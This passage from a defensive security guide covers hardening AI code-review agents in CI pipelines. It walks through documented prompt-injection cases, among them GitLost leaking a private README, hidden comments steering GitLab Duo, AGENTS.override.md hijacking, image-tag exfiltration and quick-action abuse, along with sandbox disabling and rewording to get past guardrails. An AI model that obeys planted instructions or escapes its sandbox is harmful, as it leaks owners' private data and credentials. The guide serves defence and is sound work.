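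Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic added its list of forbidden files on May 5, in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft published the details in June without a severity score. Microsoft notes that the key would not have been in the reader's environment if the reader had run in the same sandbox as the shell.

The researchers first let a frontier AI model explore the runner without access to the source code, and after an hour it had found nothing useful. They found this gap after they gave the model the action's code and the library behind it, and directed its work. A maintainer who runs a short test and sees no leak could easily miss the same kind of gap.

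### Keeping the model key outside the agent's container

All of these attacks depended on the agent being able to reach a process, file or variable that contained a credential. A container can separate the agent from the credential. It is a group of programs to which the operating system gives its own view of files, processes and network connections. GitHub's *Under the hood*, a March 2026 description of security in GitHub Agentic Workflows, explains how to run an agent in one container and keep the model key in another.

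A request to the model takes this route:

1. The harness, in a container without the key, sends the request to a proxy, a program that passes messages between two others.
2. The proxy, in a second container, adds the key and forwards the request to the model's provider.
3. The provider sends its answer to the proxy, which returns it to the harness.

The provider receives an ordinary request with a valid key, but the agent never needs a copy of that key. A shell command or file reader inside the agent's container therefore has no key to find, and no prompt can make the model reveal one. This limit is structural, so it holds even if the attacker can run any program in the container, as long as they can't break out of it.

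GitHub handles tool credentials in a similar way. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In GitHub's design, a gateway starts each tool server in its own container, and the agent sends its requests through the gateway. A tool server that reads issues has a GitHub token, but the agent has none. A hijacked agent can still make any request that the tool server accepts, so the maintainers also have to limit which tools the server offers.

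A third container acts as a firewall and lets the agent connect only to approved addresses. GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists the firewall, proxy, gateway, container software, operating system kernel and hardware as components that have to be trusted. An attacker who found a flaw in one of them might reach the key. GitHub's guarantees exclude side channels, which are indirect leaks through things like timing.

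GitHub Agentic Workflows rejects merge requests from forks by default, so the example project builds its own smaller version. Its review job starts two containers. The first runs the proxy and receives the model key. The second runs the harness and has only the files from the fetch job and a connection to the proxy. It needs no gateway because the fetch job has already collected what the model will read.

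The maintainers have to avoid reconnecting the two by accident. If they give the harness's container access to the runner's whole file system, for example, a hijacked agent might find the key in a configuration file. If they let the container reach the service that controls containers, the agent could use that service to start a new container with any access it chose.

The reviewer can no longer read the model key or send data to any server, which reduces its reach from six entries to four. It can still read the merge request and public files, change the disk inside its own container, choose the text of one comment, and spend the model account's balance. Everything it can still read is already public, so it can't leak secrets in a comment. It therefore lacks the first condition of the lethal trifecta, access to private data. Whether it passes Meta's Rule of Two depends on whether the maintainers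 count a paid model account as a sensitive system.

### What the proxy doesn't stop, and what it costs

The proxy adds the key to any request that reaches it, so a hijacked reviewer can still run up the model bill. GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. If the attacker runs a program there, that program can use the model as freely as the harness can.

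The attacker still gets less than they would from a stolen key, which they could use for anything the account allowed. With the proxy, they have to work through the review job, and their access ends when the job does. The proxy can also keep records. GitHub's proxy logs details of each model request and response, and the firewall logs each destination the agent contacts. The example project could make its proxy stop after a set number of requests, since a review should need only a few.

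The main practical difficulty is compatibility. According to GitHub, many coding agents rely on full access to the machine and break if someone simply puts them in a container. Agents that build and test code need compilers, scripts and other programs. Installing these inside the container would repeat the work of setting up the runner and add addresses to the firewall's list. GitHub calls this a fundamental trade-off between security and utility.

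It compromises by letting the agent see the runner's file system but not change most of it, and by covering selected folders with empty ones. The agent can then use the runner's installed programs, but someone has to choose the right folders to cover. The more permissive mode also gives the agent read and write access to the user's home folder and the shared temporary folder. People and programs often keep login details in home folders, and the checkout step now saves its token in a temporary one, so a project should search both before relying on this mode.

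The example project avoids most of this trouble because its reviewer reads code and never builds it, so its container needs little beyond the harness and the files under review. The maintainers still have to keep two containers up to date and have one more thing to investigate when a review fails. They also need a harness that lets them change the address for model requests. If a vendor's action doesn't allow this, they'll have to choose another harness or leave the key within the agent's reach.

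### When a credential has to stay

Sometimes a credential has to be in the agent's environment, for instance because the harness can't use a proxy or a tool requires its own GitHub login. The maintainers can then limit what the credential allows and how long it works. The table compares how long a thief could use each kind of credential.

| Credential | How long a stolen copy works | How to shorten that |
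|---|---|---|
| Model key behind a proxy | There is no copy to steal, but a hijacked reviewer can use the key until the job ends | Set a time limit on the job |
| GitHub's automatic repository token | Until the job ends, so at most six hours on GitHub's runners and 24 on a self-hosted one | Set a time limit on the job |
| Token for a GitHub App | One hour from when GitHub issues it, even if the job ends sooner | Revoke it |
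| Personal access token with an expiry date | Until that date, which was a year away for the example's organisation token | Choose an earlier date, or revoke it |
| Model API key or publishing token with no expiry date | Until someone revokes it | Replace it regularly |

At Trivy, the stolen personal access token still worked nineteen minutes after the job ran, by which time an automatic token might have expired. At Cline, the stolen token still worked after the company tried to delete it. A token with an expiry date stops working on that date even if nobody notices the theft or someone deletes the wrong token.

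A time limit on the job is the easiest improvement. If the example project's reviews take three minutes, a limit of ten minutes cuts the longest possible life of a repository token on GitHub's runners from 360 minutes to ten. The limit doesn't shorten the life of a token that the job has obtained in exchange for another. In RyotaK's attack, an attacker who made the exchange just before the job ended would still have had write access for most of an hour.

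But a short lifetime gives little protection against an attacker who is ready to act. A program can watch for a leaked token and use it within seconds, and an attacker who has hijacked the reviewer once can probably do it again to get a new token. A token that can change code for one minute is more dangerous than one that can only read public files for a year. The maintainers should therefore reduce what a token can do before they shorten its lifetime.

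Permissions can also be broader than their names suggest. Anthropic's documentation gave write access to issues as an example of an extremely limited permission. RyotaK objected that this access lets an attacker edit or delete any existing issue, and used that ability to connect the two workflows.

Microsoft recommends a separate model key for each workflow and each environment. The maintainers can then revoke the reviewer's key without interrupting anything else that uses the model. Microsoft also suggests watching the provider's usage records for sudden increases, unfamiliar network addresses, and calls to functions that the workflow has never used. The address check is less useful with GitHub's own runners, whose addresses come from a large and changing pool. The other two checks would work for the example project, because its reviewer makes the same few kinds of request every time.

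One job in the example project, the publish job, needs a token that can make changes, because it posts the comment. The maintainers give it permission to write to merge requests but no access to code, and set a two-minute time limit. No model runs in that job, and it starts only after the review job has ended.

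## Limiting what the reviewer can read and removing its shell

The example project's reviewer has no secrets left to leak now that the model key is behind a proxy, but it still has the shell from its original setup. The maintainers have to decide which tools it needs, because every tool gives the model more information for its review but also gives the same access to anyone who hijacks it.

### What each tool adds to a review

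The table starts with the least powerful design.

| Design | What the model can use | What it might newly catch | What a hijacked reviewer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The diff, plus anything ordinary code adds to the prompt | Mistakes visible in the changed lines | Control of its written answer |
| Read-only file tools on one repository | Any file in a saved copy of the project | A change that conflicts with a file outside the diff | Every file in that copy |
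| Read tools plus search | The same files, searchable by name or content | A caller of a changed function that the contributor forgot to update | Nothing more, if the search covers only the saved copy |
| Allowlisted shell | Chosen commands, such as one that shows the project's history | A change that brings back an old bug | Everything those commands can do, including things nobody expected |
| Full shell | Any program on the machine | Failures that appear only when the code runs | Everything the machine's account and network allow |

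The third column lists what each design makes possible. There is little evidence on how much reviews improve from one row to the next. GitLab says giving an agent a narrow task improves its output by keeping it focused, but offers no measurements. A project could compare two designs on its own past merge requests with known bugs.

A freeCodeCamp tutorial builds a reviewer with no tools. Ordinary code fetches the diff, removes text that looks like a password or key, and sends the rest to Claude. Claude must answer in a fixed format: a verdict of pass, warn or fail, a summary, and a list of findings, each with a severity, file, line number, evidence and recommendation. A program checks the format and substitutes a "fail" verdict if the answer doesn't match. A hijacked model can still return a false "pass" in the right format, but it can't open a file or run anything.

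To control costs, the tutorial sends this reviewer only the first 4,000 characters of the diff, so an attacker could put harmless changes first and the bug after that point. Raising the limit would cost more but wouldn't let a hijacked model do anything new. The model also can't look up a function defined elsewhere, although ordinary code can add related files to the prompt, as the scan before GitLab's review stage does.

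GitLab advises that a code review agent "should not need access to tools like run_command to be effective." The run_command tool is a shell. In GitLab's example, the agent that reads merge requests has six tools, which fetch the merge request, list its diffs, read a file, list a folder, search file contents and find files by name.

Some advice is less strict. *Codex CLI in GitHub Actions* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends Codex's "workspace-write" mode for most automated jobs, including code review. That mode lets the agent change files in its copy of the repository, which it needs to do to fix code but not to review it. Codex also has a read-only mode.

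In the example project, the reviewer gets read and search tools on a saved copy of the library, whose files are all public. This choice would be harder on a private project, because a comment could leak any extra file the reviewer can read.

Without a shell, the reviewer can't run the library's tests, but the project can run them in a separate job without secrets, under the pull_request trigger. If the maintainers want the model to see the results, they can pass them to it as text. That text is no more trustworthy than the diff, because the contributor can control it by editing the tests.

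### GitLost

Limiting what an agent can write doesn't make it safe to let the agent read widely. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, used a public issue to extract a file from a private repository. They attacked a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams describe automated tasks in ordinary language.

The workflow started when an issue was assigned. Its agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a tool for adding comments. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, public and private. The automatic token doesn't give access that broad, so somebody would have had to grant it deliberately.

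The attack went as follows:

1. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An attacker would have needed no special access to do this.
2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent followed the instructions in the issue and fetched the README file from the public repository and from a private one.
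4. It posted both files in a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them.

GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but they were prompt-level limits, since the researchers got past them by trying different wordings. They found that adding one ordinary word made the model rephrase its answer instead of refusing.

The demonstration used Noma's own repositories and exposed nothing more sensitive than a README. It shows that the configuration could leak private files, but not how many organisations use that configuration. Levi says the same attack worked with other triggers.

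The proxy and firewall in GitHub Agentic Workflows don't stop an attack like this one, because the agent reads files and posts a comment using permissions it already has. It doesn't need a stolen key or access to a blocked server. The example project's original setup, with its organisation token, allowed the same attack.

### A review that revealed a confidential issue's title

A year earlier, rogerace (2025) had reported a smaller leak in GitLab's own AI reviewer, GitLab Duo. *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* describes a way to make Duo reveal the title of an issue that a project has marked confidential. Outsiders who see a link to such an issue normally can't see its title or contents.

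The attack required a merge request in which a project member had already linked to a confidential issue. The attacker added a comment telling Duo to look up linked issues and mention their titles. GitLab's link formatting hid most of the comment, so people saw only a greeting, but Duo received the full text. When a member who could read the confidential issue next asked Duo for a review, the review included the issue's title, which anyone could then read if the project was public.

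rogerace rated the loss of confidentiality as low, and a title is much less than a file. In rogerace's tests, Duo never looked up the title without the hidden comment. But the case doesn't involve a stolen credential or an unusually powerful setup. The reviewer used the rights of the person who asked for the review, and then published its answer to people who didn't have those rights.

### Whose rights the reviewer should use

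A reviewer can act with the rights of the person who requested the review, the rights of its own account, or a combination of the two.

Giving the reviewer the requester's rights works if only the requester reads the answer, because the reviewer can't show that person anything they couldn't already see. It fails when the answer is public, as in the Duo case. On the example project, strangers with no special rights start most reviews, so the danger would come from a maintainer asking for a second review of a stranger's merge request. The reviewer would then read the attacker's text with the maintainer's rights.

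A separate account has the same rights whoever starts the review, so the maintainers can check those rights once and see in the project's records what the reviewer did. But people tend to add rights to such an account and rarely remove any. On a private project, the account may also be able to read things the requester can't, which would make it what Hardy called a confused deputy.

GitLab gives agents on its runners a composite identity, which combines a service account with the human user. In web chat and in a developer's editor, the agent has only the user's identity. A composite identity helps if the platform allows an action only when both the account and the user could perform it, because the agent then can't use permissions that only one of them has. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Duo leak, though, because the agent could still have read the confidential issue if both the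 service account and the member had access to it.

For all three choices, the maintainers should therefore let the reviewer read only what everyone who can see its comment is already allowed to read. On a public project, that means public files. The example project meets this rule by giving its fetch job a token that can read only the public library and giving the model no account.

### Why an allowlisted shell is weaker than no shell

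A maintainer who wants the model to see the project's history might allow a few harmless-looking commands and block the rest. This is safer than a full shell, but an allowlist usually approves only the command's name and lets the model choose the arguments, which can change what the command does.

RyotaK found an example in the permissions that workflows commonly give Claude. GitHub's command for viewing an issue normally takes the issue's number, but it also accepts a web address. A hijacked model could leak a secret by putting it in an address on the attacker's server and passing that address to the command. Anthropic responded with a small program that runs in place of the command and, for viewing an issue, accepts only one argument, a whole number.

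After that fix, the shell command is effectively a function that takes an issue number and returns the issue, and the maintainers could have given the model that function in the first place. Similarly, a tool for reading history could take a filename from the saved copy and return that file's last 20 changes, which would give the model what it needs and leave little for an attacker to misuse.

An allowlist also depends on the harness parsing a command the same way the shell does. *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) collects five security advisories from October 13 to 16, 2026, about coding agents and an agent toolkit. In each case the software checked something other than what it then ran. A hidden command could get past the approval check in Mistral Vibe, and Roo Code automatically approved a command that it should have blocked. JetBrains' Junie CLI and Z.ai's ZCode connected to tool servers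 listed in a stranger's project. Updates fix four of the five products, but Roo Code's developers have discontinued it, so its users have to switch to another tool.

#### Sandboxes that don't hold

Many harnesses put the shell in a sandbox in case the allowlist fails. The sandbox is only a structural limit if the agent can't switch it off. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports a flaw that let an attacker's text lead an agent to disable its sandbox without anyone's approval. Other sandboxes can be escaped. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how, in November 2026, they combined a sandbox escape with a prompt injection in OpenAI's own issue-labelling workflow.

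If the harness starts the sandbox only when the model runs a command, the sandbox does not restrict programs that the harness launches while loading the project. An agent inside a sandbox may also be able to leave a file that a trusted program outside later opens and runs.

Novee Security carried out the thefts from vendors' own repositories that eSecurity Planet reported from Black Hat. The people who configured the workflows in those repositories presumably knew the vendors' products well. According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, hidden instructions in a public issue could make Claude Code execute an attacker's code on the runner, where that code might reach access tokens. A flaw in Gemini CLI received a severity score of 10, the highest possible.

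#### What removing the shell changes in the example

A maintainer of the example project could reasonably keep the shell if they think better reviews are worth the risk. The review job has no useful credentials, and its container can connect only to the proxy, so an attacker who ran commands there would find public files but could not reach the internet directly.

But an attacker with a shell could still look for flaws in the container and the proxy, which now protect the model key. They could also write their own requests to the model. Some providers let a request turn on web search or page fetching, which run on the provider's servers, so a program in the container could use these features to get around the project's firewall. Without a shell, only the harness writes those requests, and the maintainers decide which features it uses.

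The maintainers remove the shell and every tool that can write a file, and make the saved copy of the library read-only. The reviewer can no longer change the disk in its container, so its reach falls from four entries to three. It can still read the merge request and the public files, choose the text of one comment, and spend the model account's balance. It can spend less than before, because the attacker can no longer run a program that sends its own requests to the model.

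### Code that runs without a shell tool

Taking the shell away from the model doesn't stop other parts of the system from running a stranger's code. Linters (programs that check source code for mistakes and poor style), test runners and package installers routinely do this. Many of them read a configuration file from the project they are checking, and that file may be able to specify more code to load.

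CodeRabbit, an AI review service, had this problem in January 2025. Its website said it reviewed a million repositories, and it was the most installed app in its category on GitHub. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security took control of one of CodeRabbit's production servers by opening a merge request.

CodeRabbit could run dozens of analysis tools on a merge request before posting its review. One of these was RuboCop, a linter for the Ruby language, whose configuration file can tell it to load extra Ruby code. The researchers signed up for a free trial, connected a private repository of their own, and opened a merge request containing:

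- a RuboCop configuration file that named an extension;
- the extension, which collected the server's environment variables and sent them to the researchers;
- another Ruby file, long enough that CodeRabbit would bother to run the linter.

CodeRabbit found the configuration file and passed it to RuboCop, which ran the extension. The attack needed no prompt injection, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it.

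The environment variables included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the address and password of a database, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. Customers had given the app permission to read and change their code. Anyone with its private key could create access tokens for every account that had installed it, and then copy private repositories or replace the files in a public release. Token expiry wouldn't have hindered them, because they could use the key to create new tokens.

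Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at one million, which is probably a little high. The figure came from CodeRabbit's website and, as Amiet notes, likely included projects on other platforms, which the GitHub key couldn't access. The app had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, and each could cover many repositories. The researchers looked at only a few of them, to avoid disrupting the service.

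CodeRabbit turned off RuboCop and replaced the exposed credentials within hours. Its *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* says that RuboCop had been running outside the company's sandbox, contrary to company standards, and that there was no evidence of any other unauthorised access. The company therefore already had the right protection but had failed to apply it to one tool out of dozens. It later added automatic checks that such tools run in the sandbox.

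Qodo, a competitor of CodeRabbit, had the same kind of weakness. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how a comment on a merge request led to control of a production server at Qodo. The researchers also obtained a key with administrator rights over the company's Amazon cloud account.

#### Harness settings and package installs

A harness can run untrusted code as it starts up. Tenable (2026), a security company, found that Claude Code's GitHub action copied the merge request's branch onto the runner and loaded its own settings from that branch. Those settings could name a tool server, and the action approved all such servers in advance. When someone with sufficient rights started the action on an attacker's merge request, it would launch the attacker's program with access to every secret in the workflow. Limiting the model to a list of permitted tools would not have prevented this,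 because the attack didn't require the model to call a tool. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.78.

Even a reviewer with no tools can have this problem. The job in freeCodeCamp's tutorial copies the merge request's code onto the runner and then installs the packages the code lists. The model key and the repository token are in the environment throughout. An npm package list can include scripts that run during installation, so a contributor's code could run before the model reads the diff.

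The tutorial's pull_request trigger prevents this theft when the merge request comes from a fork. If a project switched to pull_request_target to review strangers' code and left the rest of the job unchanged, it would expose the key.

The example project's review job installs nothing from the merge request. The harness and its packages come from the maintainers' list, with fixed versions. If the project wants a linter's findings in the review, it can run the linter in the separate job that runs the tests, which has no secrets, and pass the findings to the reviewer as text. Using the linter configuration from the default branch would make those findings more reliable, but the linter should stay in that job because it can have flaws itself.

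### Network limits and approved domains

Network limits make it harder for an attacker to send out stolen data or bring in new programs. GitLab lets administrators list allowed and blocked destinations for agents on its runners, but these controls don't apply to agents in web chat or in a developer's editor. According to Vaughan, Codex in workspace-write mode can reach only a proxy for OpenAI's model service.

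Most agents need more than one destination, so their owners approve a list of domains. But many domains host pages from thousands of unrelated people. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages had huggingface.co on its approved list. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* explains that this approved every page on the site, including model repositories that an attacker controlled. Versions from 0.2.54 up to 2.1.163 would fetch such a page without asking the user.

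Fetching a page also sends information to the site, if only in the address requested. SC Media reports that Novee's researchers got data out by encoding it in requests to a Hugging Face repository they controlled, apparently through the same weakness. The Copilot agent's firewall had a similar gap because it had to allow traffic to GitHub itself.

Before approving a domain, a maintainer should therefore ask whether strangers can have accounts there and see any trace of a request. Approving particular pages is safer than approving a whole site, as long as the tool checks the full address and doesn't follow redirects elsewhere. For documentation that rarely changes, the fetch job can download a fixed set of pages in advance, so the model doesn't need a web tool.

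The example's container can reach only the proxy, and the proxy can reach only the model's provider. However, the attacker may have an account with the same provider. If the proxy passed on a key that the attacker had put in a request, the request's contents could end up in that account. The proxy should therefore replace any key it receives with the project's own, and refuse requests for features that a review doesn't use.

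### Keeping the contributor's instruction files out

A reviewer with no shell and no network access will still do a bad review if its harness loads an instruction file from the merge request. Maintainers can delete such files before the review starts, block merge requests that change them, or load instructions only from the project's own branch. Deleting and blocking both depend on a list of filenames, and such lists go out of date.

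Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, examined how 12 agent harnesses assemble the text they send to a model. Most projects that use Codex put their guidance in AGENTS.md. However, Codex also looks for a file called AGENTS.override.md and, if it finds one, loads that file and ignores AGENTS.md. The researchers built an attack on a typical workflow in which Codex reviews each new merge request:

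1. The project has an AGENTS.md with its security and testing rules.
2. The attacker leaves that file alone and adds AGENTS.override.md to their merge request.
3. The workflow copies the merge request's branch onto the runner and starts Codex.
4. Codex loads the attacker's instructions and never sees the project's rules.

A workflow that deleted the contributor's AGENTS.md would miss this attack. Restoring the owners' version wouldn't stop it either, because Codex would skip the restored file. An alert for changes to AGENTS.md wouldn't go off.

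Adding the new name to the list would fix this case, but Li and colleagues found many others. Gemini CLI searches every subfolder for its instruction file, so an attacker can hide one deep in the project. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md from any folder where it reads or edits a file. Hermes Agent looks for HERMES.md first and, if it finds one, ignores AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md.

Some of the text comes from outside instruction files. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add the names of files and folders to the model's context, and a filename can contain a sentence. Claude Code adds the five most recent commit messages, which deleting files doesn't remove, to the part of the context that the model treats as most authoritative.

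Across the 12 harnesses, Li and colleagues counted 282 exploitable sources of text. Many attacks through these sources get the agent to copy a stranger's text into a file that the harness trusts more, such as its saved memory or settings. A reviewer that can't write files avoids these attacks, and running each review in a new container prevents anything from carrying over to the next. The vendors of Codex and Gemini CLI have released new versions in response to the research, and a maintainer who keeps a list of names would have to recheck it after every such release.

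It is easier to control what goes into the reviewer's folder than to list everything that must stay out. The example project's fetch job does this in three steps:

1. It copies the library's default branch without the Git history, which leaves no commit messages for the harness to load.
2. It saves the merge request's title, description and diff in a single text file, whose name the maintainers chose.
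3. It passes the copy and the text file to the review job.

The contributor's files never appear in the folder under their own names, so the harness can't load one as guidance from the owners, even if a future version looks for different filenames. This works better than putting the contributor's files in a subfolder, which some harnesses would search. The maintainers use the default branch even if the merge request targets another one, because the contributor chooses the target and might pick an old branch with outdated rules.

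The model still reads a proposed AGENTS.override.md, since the diff contains every line of a new file, and it might follow the instructions there. But the text now arrives as part of the change under review, without the authority that made instruction files so effective in the experiments by Isbarov and colleagues.

The arrangement makes large changes a little harder to review, because the model has to work out the new version of a file from the old version and the diff. The fetch job can add complete new versions to the same text file when they aren't too long.

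Maintainers also need to check instruction files before merging them, because an accepted file becomes part of the default branch and guides every later review. They should require a maintainer's approval for changes to the instruction files they know about, and look up any unfamiliar file that seems meant for an AI tool. If the harness allows it, they can turn off instruction files and put the project's review rules in the workflow file, which a merge request can't change until a maintainer accepts it.

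## Giving the reviewer one place to write

A hijacked reviewer on the example project can still choose the text of one comment. The publish job's token can change much more than one comment, and platforms turn some comment text into links, images, notifications or commands. The maintainers therefore have no guarantee, as they have assumed so far, that the comment will be posted on the merge request under review and will only display words.

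### What else a commenting token allows

GitHub has no permission limited to posting one comment on one merge request. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, a program can comment if it has write permission for either "Issues" or "Pull requests", and both permissions cover the whole repository. The two overlap because GitHub treats every merge request as a kind of issue. The table shows what else each one allows, with some rows taken from GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests*.

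| Action | "Issues" write | "Pull requests" write |
|---|---|---|
| Post a comment | Yes | Yes |
| Edit or delete existing comments | Yes | Yes |
| Retitle or close a merge request | Yes | Yes |
| Pin a comment on an issue | Yes | No |
| Update a merge request's branch from the main one | No | Yes |
| Approve a merge request | No | Yes |
| Merge it | No | No |

The approval row relies on Typo's *github app permissions details*, a help page for an app that uses the "Pull requests" permission to approve merge requests. The page says the app also uses this permission to merge them, but GitHub requires write access to the repository's contents for merging.

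Neither permission is clearly narrower. "Issues" doesn't allow approvals, which count towards merging on some projects, but it covers every issue in the repository. RyotaK's second attack on Claude Code's action depended on that access. The example project chose "Pull requests", so a mistake in its publish job could delete a maintainer's comment or approve a stranger's change.

On GitLab, a token's rights depend on its role, which applies to the whole project. According to *Careful Where You Code* (Amiet, 2024), a token that posts a reviewer's comments has at least the Reporter role in practice, and it may have the more powerful Developer or Maintainer role.

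The platform therefore can't limit the reviewer to one comment through the token alone. Ordinary code between the model and the token, called the publisher step, has to enforce that limit. It has to check the comment's destination, and two attacks show what else it has to check.

### A comment that ran commands

PR-Agent is an open-source AI reviewer that answers questions posted as comments on a merge request. Amiet's attack on it used GitLab's quick actions, short commands typed into a comment to change the merge request. GitLab runs these commands with the rights of whoever posts the comment.

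1. The attacker, who isn't a member of the public project, asks PR-Agent a question in a comment.
2. PR-Agent puts the question straight into its prompt, and text in the question makes the model include a quick action in its answer.
3. PR-Agent posts the answer with its own token.
4. GitLab finds the command in the new comment and runs it with PR-Agent's rights.

Amiet found that a stranger could approve a merge request this way, close it, retitle it, lock its discussion or change its target branch. Merging didn't work, because GitLab requires the hash of the latest commit in a separate field, which PR-Agent never fills in. PR-Agent only posted a comment in this attack, so limiting its model to a single commenting tool would not have helped.

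A second flaw let a comment override PR-Agent's settings, including the address of the GitLab server. An attacker could use such a comment to make PR-Agent send its access token to a server of their choice. A publisher step should therefore take its settings only from the maintainers' files.

PR-Agent's sample workflow for GitHub also gave its token write access to code. One project left the list of permissions out of its workflow file, perhaps to be safer. But its repository was created before 2023, so GitHub applied an older default that allowed almost everything, including starting other workflows. Maintainers should write out the publish job's permissions, even when they want very few.

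### An answer that sent out private code

An AI tool can leak data without posting anything if a browser displays its answer. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* (May 2025) describes an attack on GitLab Duo's chat, which answers each person's questions using that person's access rights.

1. The attacker hides instructions in a merge request on a public project. Descriptions, comments, commit messages and source code all worked as hiding places.
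2. A developer who also works on a private project asks Duo about the merge request.
3. Duo reads code changes from the private project and writes an image tag into its answer. The image's address is on the attacker's server and contains the private code in encoded form.
4. The developer's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the code with it, to the attacker.

GitLab was already cleaning Duo's answers with DOMPurify, a standard library for removing dangerous HTML. But by default DOMPurify allows images, forms and links, because its main purpose is to stop scripts. Duo's chat also displayed each answer line by line as it arrived, so the page could treat a tag as live HTML before later lines showed that it belonged inside a code block.

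Legit Security reported the problem in February 2025, and GitLab fixed it by no longer displaying such tags when they point outside gitlab.com. The private code leaked through a chat answer in this case, but a posted comment can also contain an image. A publisher step avoids the line-by-line problem by waiting for the model's complete output before checking it.

### Specifying the publisher step

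On the example project, the publisher step makes up the whole publish job. The reviewer returns a list of findings, each with a severity, a file, a line number and a message, and the publisher does the rest:

```
number = merge request number, from the event
commit = commit hash, from the event

if the review file is over 50,000 characters: fail
review = the file, parsed as JSON
if a field is missing, unexpected or of the wrong type: fail
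if there are more than 20 findings: fail

body = "Automated review of commit " + commit
for each finding:
    if severity is not "low", "medium" or "high": fail
    if line is not a whole number from 1 to 999,999: fail
    body += new line + "- " + severity + ", "
            + clean(file, 200) + ", line " + line + ": "
            + clean(message, 500)

write body to the project's review comment on merge request number

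clean(text, limit):
    turn line breaks into spaces
    drop control characters and invisible characters
    if text matches the format of a known credential: fail
    cut text to limit
    replace web addresses with "link removed"
    put a space after every @ sign
    put a backslash before every Markdown or HTML symbol

fail:
    write a fixed message that the automatic review did not finish
    stop
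```

The merge request's number comes from the event, never from the model, because a hijacked reviewer could otherwise post a false review on somebody else's merge request. The event also supplies the commit hash, which goes into the comment so that readers can tell if the contributor has changed the code since the review. For this to work, the fetch job has to collect the diff for that exact commit.

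The publisher starts every line of the comment with its own words, so the model's text can never start a line. A GitLab quick action has to start a line with a slash, so this is safer than searching for a list of known commands. GitHub doesn't have GitLab's quick actions, but other bots on a project may respond to commands in comments. The publisher also cleans the filename, because the contributor chooses the names of new files.

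The order of the steps in `clean` matters. An attacker could hide a key or a web address from a check by putting an invisible character in the middle of it, so the publisher removes those characters before it checks for keys and addresses. It adds the backslashes last because they would otherwise break up the patterns that the checks look for.

The publisher updates its earlier comment if there is one, so a contributor who pushes 50 times can't fill the page with 50 reviews. It finds that comment by looking for a marker that the maintainers chose, and it also checks the comment's author because anyone can copy the marker into their own comment.

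When a check fails, the publisher still posts a fixed message. If it posted nothing, an attacker could make the review fail on purpose, and a busy maintainer might take the silence to mean the review found no problems.

Most of these limits hold even if the attacker writes the whole review file. The comment still goes to the right merge request, in the right format, with at most 20 findings and at most 14,000 characters, counted before escaping, of the model's filenames and messages. The credential check is weaker, as Microsoft's test showed, and is only a backup here. Removing links leaves readers with nothing to click, but the attacker can still describe a web address in words.

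This strictness makes the reviews less pleasant to use because contributors get no formatted code suggestions or links to documentation. The maintainers could allow links to the library's own documentation by having the model choose from a numbered list of pages and having the publisher fill in the address.

### Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows already includes a publisher step, which GitHub calls safe outputs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated October 1, describes it in detail. A comment goes through these stages:

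1. The agent, which has only a read-only token, calls a tool for adding a comment. The tool checks the request's format and saves it to a file.
2. After the agent exits, GitHub passes the file to later jobs as an artifact.
3. A second AI model looks for signs of an attack.
4. A job with a write token checks the request again, cleans the text and posts the comment.

The table marks which protections would hold if the attacker chose everything the agent and the checking model wrote.

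| Protection | What it does | Structural? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | Keeps the write token out of the agent's job and delays every write until the agent has exited | Yes |
| Operation filter | Allows only the kinds of change that the project has turned on | Yes |
| Limits | By default, one comment per run, with at most 65,536 characters, ten mentions and 50 links | Yes |
| Target check | Takes the merge request's number from the event and ignores any number from the agent | Yes, with the default setting |
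| Text cleaning | Removes hidden characters and HTML comments, and disables some commands, mentions and unsafe links | Yes, for the patterns it covers |
| Secret removal | Looks for registered secrets and text that resembles a credential | No, because the agent can disguise a secret |
| AI threat check | Asks a model whether the output looks malicious | No |

If an agent requests more changes of one kind than the limit allows, GitHub rejects all the requests of that kind. Posting only the first few might leave a task half done. The posting job also discards any field that the tool's format doesn't include, so an agent can't add an extra setting.

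Some of these protections depend on the project's configuration. A project can remove the limit on the number of changes, or set the target to an asterisk, which lets the agent choose the issue or merge request. GitHub filters links by site only if the project lists the allowed sites. Without that list, a hijacked agent could post up to 50 links to a phishing page. The example project would want to keep the default target and set that list.

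GitHub's command filter disables a slash command only at the start of the text. A project that copies the filter for use on GitLab should check every line. When the posting job adds a comment, it has write permission for both issues and merge requests. Any other commenting program has the same coarse rights, so the job's own code must prevent their misuse.

GitHub calls its filtering, moderation and secret removal "deterministic analysis", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. These checks are predictable but can still miss private data. A filter for links or credentials wouldn't recognise an ordinary paragraph from a private file, for instance, and the agent in GitLost leaked private text through a comment it had permission to post. By default, the October specification restricts sending data from private workflows to public places, but projects can turn this restriction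 off outside strict mode.

#### The AI threat check

GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the check in stage 3. GitHub turns it on automatically for any workflow with safe outputs, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent. The model receives the agent's output, any code changes and a description of the workflow's purpose, then checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. Detecting any of these blocks the output, as does a failure of the check itself, such as a network error.

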